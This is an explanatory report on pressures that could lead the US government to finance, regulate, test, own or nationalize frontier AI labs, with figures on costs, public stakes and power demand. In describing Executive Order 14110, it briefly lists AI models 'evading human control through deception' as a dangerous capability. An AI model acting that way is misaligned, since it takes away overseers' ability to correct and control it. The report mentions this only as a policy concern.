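# Why governments may take a larger part in frontier AI development

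## What state involvement in frontier AI means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. A small number of companies, usually called frontier labs, do most of that work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab trains a model by running vast numbers of calculations over text, code and images. These calculations set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centers needed to train and run a model.

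State involvement is any role a government takes in frontier AI development beyond enforcing general law. A government can finance a lab, test its models, restrict who may use them, direct its research or own it outright. As of December 2026, the US government neither owned nor ran a frontier lab, but its agencies tested models before release, used them for intelligence work, and had once restricted access to a model.

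Private leadership is historically unusual for a technology of such military interest. The US government organized and paid for the first nuclear weapons and the early space program, and it was almost the only customer for either. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, could sell access to their models to ordinary businesses and consumers, so investors paid for the compute, and the people who knew how to build models went to work where the compute was. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, estimate that by 2024 the industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that a sudden advance may catch a government unprepared because labs understand their technology better than regulators do.

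### Ownership, control and the steps between

A government can control an AI company without owning it. Ownership means having legal title to a company and a claim on its profits, while control is the ability to decide what the company does, which a government can get through a contract, a license or an order. The word "nationalization" is misleading because it suggests a change of owner. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as only the extreme end of a continuum. It gives more weight to who has custody of a model, who gets access to it, and who holds release authority, which is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a lab makes a model available.

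Writers use "soft nationalization" in different senses. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the term to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. In the older sense, which Cheng and Katzke introduced in 2024, it means growing government control over private labs through many instruments, of which equity stakes are only one. Hard nationalization means that a government owns and operates a lab, or formally seizes it.

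The possibilities form a rough ladder:

1. Support. The government provides money, land, power or permits. Intel, the American chipmaker, had received $2.2 billion by August 2025 in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes domestic chip production.
2. Visibility. Officials find out what the labs are building, by demanding reports or by testing models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed a reporting duty of this kind.
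3. Conditional permission. A lab may train or release a model only on terms that the government accepts. The temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was a step in this direction.
4. Operational integration. The labs' models and staff become part of the government's own operations. Anthropic engineers have worked inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to assist with cyber operations against China, according to the Cairo Review.
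5. Part ownership. The government takes shares, as it did when it bought 9.9% of Intel in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated 5% public stakes in the leading AI companies, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.
6. Full operation. A public body owns the lab and runs it. No American frontier lab is in this position, though Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* contains a proposal to manage the labs' research like that of the national laboratories and their computing like a water or power utility.

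The Cairo Review expects the United States to move through rungs two to four in order. On rung two, labs report on their training runs, computing clusters and security incidents, and submit models for evaluation. On rung three, the government gets a say over risky deployments, which users qualify for access, and the release of weights. Rung four brings classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds those stages inadequate, or after a crisis. A takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, and the labs' cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products would complicate it further. The Cairo Review therefore expects something like the defense industry, with private owners, security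 clearances and government priority in an emergency.

So far, state involvement has not followed these stages in order. By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were already working inside the NSA while pre-release testing was still voluntary, so the third stage had begun before the first was finished. Part ownership fits the sequence least well, since a shareholder may have less say than a regulator. The stages are better understood as kinds of involvement that a government can combine or skip.

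### Cheng and Katzke's argument

Cheng and Katzke expected the US government to gain much more control over frontier AI, but disagreed with predictions at the time that it would absorb the labs into a new Manhattan Project. They argue that private American labs lead the field and that advanced AI will matter for national security, including through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Because the US government has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority, they expect it to seek more influence over the labs as the models improve, at least where security is at stake.

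One analysis lists thirteen sets of policy levers that could give a government influence over frontier AI development, in four groups: management and governance, operational control, security and containment, and financial ownership. The levers in each set range from mild to drastic. To limit development, for instance, the government might first require labs to disclose large training runs, then approve such runs in advance, then license developers, and in an extreme case ban training above some threshold. Oversight could mean access to monitoring data or officials stationed permanently inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. In order of increasing control, shareholding could mean a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25%, a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, a majority holding like the one the US government took in General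 Motors in 2009, or a complete buyout.

They expect gradual escalation because they picture the government choosing, at each point, a package of levers strong enough to address current concerns and still legally and politically feasible. Total nationalization does badly on both counts. It is hard to do, because several of the labs' parent companies were worth over $1 trillion each in 2024 and had integrated their labs into the rest of their business. It might also damage the country's lead in AI, which the government wants to protect and which American policymakers tend to credit to private competition. And if monitoring, licensing and contracts already meet the security concern, a takeover adds cost for little gain. They therefore see it as a last resort. In the most extreme of their three illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, the government does buy a company outright, but it is a biotech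 startup whose software makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and a startup is much easier to buy than Google.

Readers who replied in 2024 mostly liked the gradual picture but doubted its limit on how far government involvement would go. One objected that the case against hard nationalization treats AI as a normal technology. If the government came to believe that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was coming and could be catastrophic, the reader argued, it would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles and nationalize AI development or do something practically equivalent. Cheng and Katzke's side answered that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cyber capabilities or China's access, and can get them without owning anything. They also expected policymakers to take several years to become as worried as AI researchers were. The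 government would start using policy levers during those years, and whether it went further would depend largely on whether they worked.

Which side is right depends on how alarmed the government becomes, and events up to late 2026 cannot settle that question. Both sides expect government control to be partial but rising at first, so seeing this happen is weak evidence for either view of where it ends up.

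A second complaint was about the term "soft nationalization" itself. Most American industries are heavily regulated, and nobody says that the government has softly nationalized them. Cheng and Katzke conceded that ordinary contracts and some forms of oversight seem too slight for the name. One reader added that people who would accept monitoring might object to it if it were called nationalization. The complaint has some merit. A label that covers everything from a routine disclosure form to a majority shareholding will seem to fit almost anything a government does, whereas a specific claim such as "the government will acquire release authority" could turn out to be false.

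### From a pressure to a power

A driver is a pressure that gives a government a reason to increase its involvement, such as the need for capital or rivalry with China. A reason to act does not by itself give the government power over a lab, and five questions help to trace how one could lead to the other. What pressure arises? What does the government want as a result, such as a factory, a report, a veto or a working military system? Which instrument, such as a statute, a contract or a budget, can it use to get that? What power does the instrument confer? Where can this process break down? A company may refuse, a court may intervene, the next president may reverse course, or private investors may solve the problem first.

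The Intel deal shows how high costs and a government's interest in a technology can lead to part state ownership with very little control. Advanced chipmaking is expensive, and Intel was spending more than $100 billion to expand its American sites. The U.S. government wanted leading-edge chips made at home, some of them for the military. It had already awarded Intel $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that were still unpaid, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to supply trusted chips to the Defense Department. In August 2025 it agreed to convert this $8.9 billion into 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each.

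The U.S. government's stake in Intel gives it almost no formal power over the company. The stake carries no board seat and no governance or information rights, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also gave up the claw-back and profit-sharing terms attached to the $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid out. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) notes that "[g]rants have strings that these stocks don't," so the government lost leverage when it moved from supporting Intel to owning part of it.

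The one real condition attached to the government's stake in Intel is a warrant to buy a further 5% of the company at $20 a share. The government can use it only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips. With the share price above $20, the warrant discourages Intel from giving up that majority, because the government could then buy shares below the market price at the other shareholders' expense.

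By November 2026 the US government had stakes in 40 companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, regards these stakes as bids for control with no plan for exit. The written terms of the Intel deal don't support that view, but they may not capture all of the government's influence. A government that is a company's largest shareholder, as well as its customer and regulator, might get its way informally without ever voting its shares, and that influence would be hard to measure.

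### The baseline before 2026

The US government's first formal authority over the frontier labs came from a different pressure, the fear of dangerous capabilities, and was meant to obtain information. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, covers "dual-use foundation models". It defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

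Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize orders and support industries for national defense. Under it, the Commerce Department was to require developers to report their training activities, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until Commerce set other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

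These provisions let the Commerce Department require a report on a training run but not stop one. The department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies above the thresholds would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

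President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons he gave were general, concerning diversity programs, the border, climate policy and overregulation, and none was specific to AI. The Cairo Review credits the order with making it normal to treat frontier models as assets that the state may inspect. It may have done so, but that principle is not yet very secure if a president can suspend it with one signature. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, since a president cannot repeal a statute.

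The voluntary arrangements lasted longer. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The new administration kept the institute but changed its emphasis and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

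CAISI renegotiated the two agreements to fit the administration's priorities and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements allow developers to hand over versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what a model can do without those safeguards. This gives them a closer look than the 2023 reporting duty did, but it depends on the labs' consent. The center changed its name in autumn 2026, and NIST still describes its agreements with companies as voluntary in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

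## Capital requirements and public ownership stakes

The need for capital could lead most directly to public ownership if a lab cannot raise enough money from private investors and turns to the government, which can ask for shares or a say in return. In 2026, politicians and lab executives also discussed the argument that the labs have become so valuable that the public should own part of them. Evidence that investors are eager to fund the labs weakens the case for public money but strengthens the case for a public share of the gains.

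### What frontier AI costs

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that by July 2026 the most expensive training run on record had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Its data, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, imply that the record has roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. Both growth rates are estimates, because labs rarely publish what a run cost. In 2024, Epoch AI had found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

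A final training run is a small part of what a lab spends, because the lab also needs compute for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

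Data centers cost even more. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it as high as $50 billion. The Information estimates that the world could need close to $7 trillion of data center investment by 2030.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the quarter, but only $51 billion of that went to its cloud division.

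Anthropic's finances improved quickly during 2026. In late 2025, its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year before. Anthropic still reported a loss of $80 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge, recorded because investors held notes convertible into shares and those notes became more valuable as the company did. Without that charge and some other non-cash items, it made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

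OpenAI was probably in a weaker position. According to Epoch AI, its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion by February 2026 (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026), but it had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. Unless its revenue doubled within months, OpenAI would have to pay for much of that compute with investors' money.

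### When private money could run out

The argument for state finance is that if the cost of the largest AI project keeps multiplying, it will eventually exceed what any group of private investors can or will pay, and only a government could fund the next one.

Suppose the largest project costs C today and the cost grows g-fold a year. After t years the cost is C × gᵗ. If private investors will put at most K into one project, they reach that ceiling when C × gᵗ = K. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

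t = ln(K/C) / ln(g).

A cost that starts at $50 billion and doubles every year reaches a $500 billion ceiling in 3.3 years. If it grows 1.5-fold a year instead, it reaches the ceiling in 5.7 years.

| Yearly growth in cost (g) | Years to a $500 billion ceiling | Years to a $1 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

All these numbers are illustrative. Fifty billion dollars is about what Huang thinks a gigawatt can cost, but nobody knows where the ceiling is. The table shows that the answer depends more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. When costs double every year, investors willing to pay twice as much postpone the problem by only one year.

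The formula's weakness is that it assumes a fixed ceiling, K. If the ceiling grows h-fold a year, the time until the cost reaches it becomes ln(K/C) / ln(g/h). With the cost doubling each year and the ceiling growing 1.5-fold, that time rises from 3.3 years to 8. If the ceiling grows as fast as the cost, the cost never reaches it.

The private capital available to frontier AI developers has so far grown faster than many people expected. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. About $34.5 billion was for Google-designed AI chips, which a company created for the purpose would own and lease to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion was for data centers at five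 sites. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. A year after announcing the plan, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The four big technology companies also show signs of financial strain. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell to $62 billion over the year to September 2026, from $209 billion the year before, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after disappointing results, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Meta began selling $35 billion of new shares, according to Second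 Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). These companies used to pay for data centers out of profits but increasingly need lenders and new shareholders, who can refuse to fund them.

Introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck in the buildout. This and Epoch AI's view could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The three companies rent out AI computing and are much smaller than Google or Amazon, so they would run short of credit first. Epoch AI's example depended on Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, which promised to cover part of the lenders' losses. It shows that a lab with rich suppliers can borrow on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the suppliers also ran short of capital.

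Frontier labs may still need more capital as AI prices fall, because those prices are for things models can already do, and the labs are trying to build models that can do more. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary with the task and method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. If the cost of matching last year's model falls 13-fold in a year, but the next model would have cost 45 times as much as the last one at last year's prices, the lab's bill still rises about 3.5-fold.

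Hardware follows the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, but the compute used in a frontier training run grows fivefold. Together, these rates imply that training costs grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. Labs have spent the savings on larger models because otherwise a rival that did so would overtake them. Cheaper models also attract more use, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that a lab must often buy capacity before it knows how many customers it will have.

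Falling prices weaken the case for government spending on frontier AI. If last year's best model costs a tenth as much this year, a government has little reason to pay for the frontier unless being a year behind is unacceptable.

The need for capital probably does little by itself to draw governments into frontier AI development. The funding argument is most likely to fail when private money reaches its limit, because labs would then naturally build smaller data centers and progress would slow. Worldwide AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that sharply accelerating compute production would require dramatic changes in the economy. Slower growth becomes a reason for state involvement only if officials believe that the country must avoid it, for example because China would catch up.

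### Credit support and the "backstop" episode

Before a government buys shares in a lab, it can help the lab borrow, usually through loan guarantees, tax credits or purchase commitments.

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower defaults. It pays nothing upfront, and lenders charge less because they take less risk. In Anthropic's chip financing, Broadcom played the role a government might. Epoch AI found that lenders charged 5.75% on a $24 billion portion that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it did not. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth at most that much, because the supported lenders also get their money back first. But a guarantee gives lenders less reason to check whether the project makes sense.

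A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its investment from its tax bill. A 35% credit would cut the cost of a $38 billion data center to about $25 billion, if all of it qualified. If costs double every year, making each project 35% cheaper would delay a funding ceiling by only about seven months.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy computing or access to models. The developer can show the contract to lenders as evidence of future income, much as Anthropic's five-year lease supported its chip financing. A purchase commitment usually gives the government more influence than a tax credit does, because a customer can specify what it wants.

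OpenAI asked the federal government for financial help on October 27, 2025, in a letter to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It wanted the administration to extend the 35% federal tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and suppliers of grid equipment such as transformers. It also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain.

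The letter drew little attention until November 5, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference. She described financing from a mix of banks, private equity and perhaps government, and used the word "backstop" for a federal guarantee that would help secure it. Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other frontier companies would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories.

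Friar and Altman retracted the idea of guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, but not the request for a wider tax credit, which would cut the cost of the same buildings. The credit might well cost the public more than a guarantee. On a $30 billion project, a 35% credit costs the public $10.5 billion for certain. Guaranteeing the full amount would cost less on average, unless the chance of losing everything were above 35%. The guarantee still drew more political opposition, probably because only the guarantee sounds like a bailout.

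Sacks's answer is good if only one lab is in trouble. If a company fails because its models are worse, its customers can go elsewhere. The answer is weaker if the whole market falls, because the other labs would be short of money at the same time.

### Rescue after a market collapse

A general collapse could lead to public ownership through the labs' debts. Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth $630 billion, by Tully's count, and must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppose revenue stops growing, investors refuse to put in more money, and the lab misses payments to the companies that lease it chips and buildings. Those companies then cannot repay their own lenders, and Broadcom, which reportedly has up to $29 billion at stake in Anthropic's chip financing, has to cover part of the loss. Lenders seize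 chips and sell them when demand is low, so they recover less than planned. Cloud companies lose revenue they had counted on. Facing losses among banks, insurers and credit funds, and perhaps the shutdown of models its own agencies use, the government provides money in exchange for shares.

Anthropic seems far from this. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, according to Tully, enough to pay for about three years of compute at its late-2026 rate without any revenue. But its commitments grow over time, so that margin would shrink if sales fell short of expectations.

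The US government followed this sequence in 2008–09. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and when the housing market fell it could not meet its obligations. Officials feared that its failure would bring down those banks. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government received a 79.9% stake. Total support later peaked at about $182 billion. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, and the government gained about $23 billion overall.

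The US government rescued General Motors because it feared for jobs and the network of parts suppliers. The Bush administration made emergency loans in December 2008, and the Obama administration took the company through bankruptcy in 2009. The Treasury put in about $50 billion and ended up with about 61% of the new company. It sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost roughly $11 billion overall. Officials promised to stay out of daily management, but before the bankruptcy they had made the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign.

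A failing frontier lab would resemble AIG more than General Motors. Frontier labs employ few people for their size, but suppliers' guarantees and long leases tie them to many other companies, as AIG's contracts tied it to the banks. Both rescues show that a government can take majority ownership within days or months when it thinks a failure would spread, and give up its stake within about five years.

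A government rescue like those of 2008 and 2009 would be legally harder now. In 2010, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from designing an emergency loan program to save a single company, and the fund that paid for the General Motors rescue stopped making new commitments. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to rescue an AI lab, unless the administration found money already set aside for something else, as it did when it turned Intel's chip grants into shares. A failing lab could also go through ordinary bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it drops contracts it cannot afford. Google or Microsoft might buy a failed lab's models and hire its staff before any public takeover.

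In August 2026, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if the market abandons them. In their essay, republished on Schneier on Security, they argue that the companies may never earn a lasting profit. Frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and differ little from one another, while competitors give away open-weight models that are nearly as good. But they also argue that many people use the labs' products and would miss them. The new agencies would provide publicly run research and utility-style computing. Shareholders and executives would get no golden parachute, and pay would follow civil service scales.

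Schneier and Nathan Sanders made their proposal conditional on a collapse, but events so far have gone the other way. Anthropic earned about $2 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025, according to Tully. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). These results delay the proposal but don't refute it.

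Running the labs would be a bigger problem than buying them. After a crash the shares might cost almost nothing, but the data centers would still need money every year. Anthropic's compute bill was running at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026, and OpenAI had planned about $50 billion. Together that is almost half of the $200 billion that the proposal gives for the whole federal research portfolio. The proposal would reduce the bill by ending rival training runs. That might work if the government cared only about useful public services, but it would conflict with trying to stay ahead of other countries or the remaining private labs. The pay scale makes this worse, since the proposal accepts that unhappy researchers could leave, and a lab without its researchers would be worth much less.

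### Shares for the public

Proposals to share the gains assume the opposite, that the labs will make enormous profits. The government would take shares in the labs, and the returns would go to the public. This would not help a lab raise capital, because a company that gives away 5% of its shares receives no money for them. Each existing owner would also hold a slightly smaller part of the company.

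The Trump administration was already used to holding shares in companies. Besides taking a stake in Intel, it agreed in May 2026 to give about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, in exchange for equity, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The government paid for those shares with grants, whereas OpenAI proposed that labs donate theirs. By June 2026, White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. In April 2026, OpenAI also published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to American households.

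President Trump confirmed the talks on June 5. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public," which would make the public a partner of the companies. He mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although Anthropic was staying out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Later that month he said of the public that "it would make 'em rich," according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said the two of them were not that far apart on economics.

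The 5% figure became public in early July. According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), 5% of OpenAI was then worth $42.6 billion and 5% of Anthropic $48.25 billion. Together, the two stakes would be worth about $700 for each of America's roughly 130 million households. If a fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each household would get $28 a year. Senator Sanders's 50% figure would raise those amounts to about $7,000 and $280. At Anthropic's November valuation, its stake would be worth 50% more, but a 5% share of both labs would still not make households rich unless the labs grew many times over.

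Including the technology giants would increase both the total value of the public stakes and the resistance to them. Alphabet lost $500 billion in market value in a drop of almost 13%, leaving it worth about $3.3 trillion. A 5% stake would therefore be worth around $170 billion. Most of Alphabet's income comes from older businesses such as search, and its directors would have to explain to shareholders why they were giving away a share of those businesses.

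By December 2026 there was no known government stake in a frontier lab. The talks were at an early stage in July, and a stake might need an act of Congress. Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes share classes for founders, employees, business partners, ordinary investors and the trust that helps govern the company, but none for the government. Senator Sanders's version would also need a law, and taking half of a company by force would raise the problem of compensating its owners. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

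Even a large stake might bring little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the government held half of the ordinary voting shares, it would have about a quarter of the votes on those matters. The trust, which has no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A law that forced a company to hand over shares could also require different voting rights.

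### The regulator as a shareholder

A government that owns part of a lab also regulates it, and the two roles can conflict. Suppose it held 5% of Anthropic at the IPO price, and its safety testers wanted to block a release. If blocking it reduced the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7.5 billion, which would give officials a financial reason to approve the release.

The government already has an interest in every company's profits, because it taxes them at 21%. A 5% stake would add a claim on 5% of after-tax profit, raising the government's share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. For small stakes, the conflict of interest depends less on the amount than on which companies the government partly owns. Corporate tax applies to all companies, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to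 favor OpenAI over Anthropic when they award contracts or enforce rules. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would remove that bias, but would give officials a reason to favor those labs over new companies and open-weight models that might take their customers.

US Steel is the best test so far, and there the government did not act like an investor protecting its returns. To win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel, the company gave the government a "golden share" that lets officials veto plant closures, as Deutscher explains. The administration then used the share to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, according to the R Street Institute. So the greater risk may be that officials use their position for whatever is politically useful, rather than that they go easy on a company to protect its share price.

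The case also shows how a regulator can acquire a stake. US Steel needed the government's permission, and the government required a golden share in return. Labs could face similar pressure. In the same week that the 5% idea became public, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had placed on Anthropic's Fable model. Nothing suggests the two events were connected, but a company facing such controls might find it hard to refuse a request for shares.

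Non-voting shares held by an independent fund would limit what officials could demand as owners. The government would still have a financial interest in the company and could still pressure it as a regulator or customer. The fund's managers and the safety testers could also work for separate agencies, though a president may be able to replace the heads of both.

The R Street Institute rejects public stakes of any size. It argues that the United States leads in AI because private companies are free to experiment and fail, and that officials who own part of an industry will end up choosing which companies and technical approaches survive. This is a serious objection to Schneier and Nathan Sanders's public agencies, but a weaker one to a passive 5% holding, which leaves product decisions with the company. R Street treats the two as versions of the same mistake, which makes sense only if small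 stakes tend to grow. The Intel deal, which carries no voting power, is some evidence that small stakes can stay small, but it was little more than a year old in late 2026.

R Street's second argument is about favoritism. R Street cites OECD reports that politicians interfere in state-owned companies and use them for patronage. It also cites the economist Alfred Kahn's warning that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies. Kahn later helped to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected American airlines from competition. But the board regulated private airlines without owning them, so Kahn's warning applies equally to licensing or to any special AI regulator and is no particular reason to fear public ownership stakes.

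The objection that fits AI best concerns speech. People increasingly get information from models, and a government with influence over a lab could press it to change the political content of its models' output. R Street gives the example of Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage. He did this without the government owning any part of the broadcasters, which suggests that officials can already apply such pressure through regulation. Shares would give them another way to apply it, one that is harder for outsiders to see because an owner can make requests in private.

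R Street prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone over public ownership. The arithmetic mostly supports this as a way to share profits. A 5% stake is worth about 4% of pre-tax profit, so raising the corporate tax rate by four percentage points would bring in about as much from the same companies, without giving officials shares they could misuse. The main advantage of shares is that they can raise money sooner. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 would have produced about $340 million in tax at the 21% rate, if all of it had been taxable, whereas 5% of the company was worth $75 billion in November. A public fund could sell some of its shares at that price right away, while a tax would raise comparable sums only if the company earns the profits investors expect.

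## Electricity, land and permits

A frontier lab needs government approvals to power a large data center, which gives officials leverage they lack when the lab raises billions of dollars by selling shares. State regulators approve the terms on which a utility serves a big new customer. A long transmission line needs permits from the states it crosses and often from federal agencies, and a nuclear reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A lab can build on federal land only if an agency agrees to lease it.

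### How much power, and how soon

A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). American power plants generate roughly 4,300 TWh a year, so one such site takes about 0.2% of the total. If it ran at 80% of full power on average, it would use about 7 TWh.

The largest planned site is ten times as big. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing a 10 GW campus at Portsmouth, Ohio, partly on the grounds of a former federal uranium plant. OpenAI has taken a ten-year lease there and expects the first capacity in 2028, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Running at full power all year, the campus would use 87.6 TWh, about 2% of US generation.

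Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The increase equals the consumption of 17 to 46 one-gigawatt sites running continuously. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency expected US data centers to use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, equal to 27 such sites. Portsmouth alone would account for more than a third of that. Developers have announced many other gigawatt campuses, so either the forecast is too low or many of these projects will be finished late or never built. Both are plausible. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, which inflates apparent demand, but real growth has also been fast. In the grid region that covers much of the Midwest, data center capacity has grown 43% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles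 it about every two years (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*).

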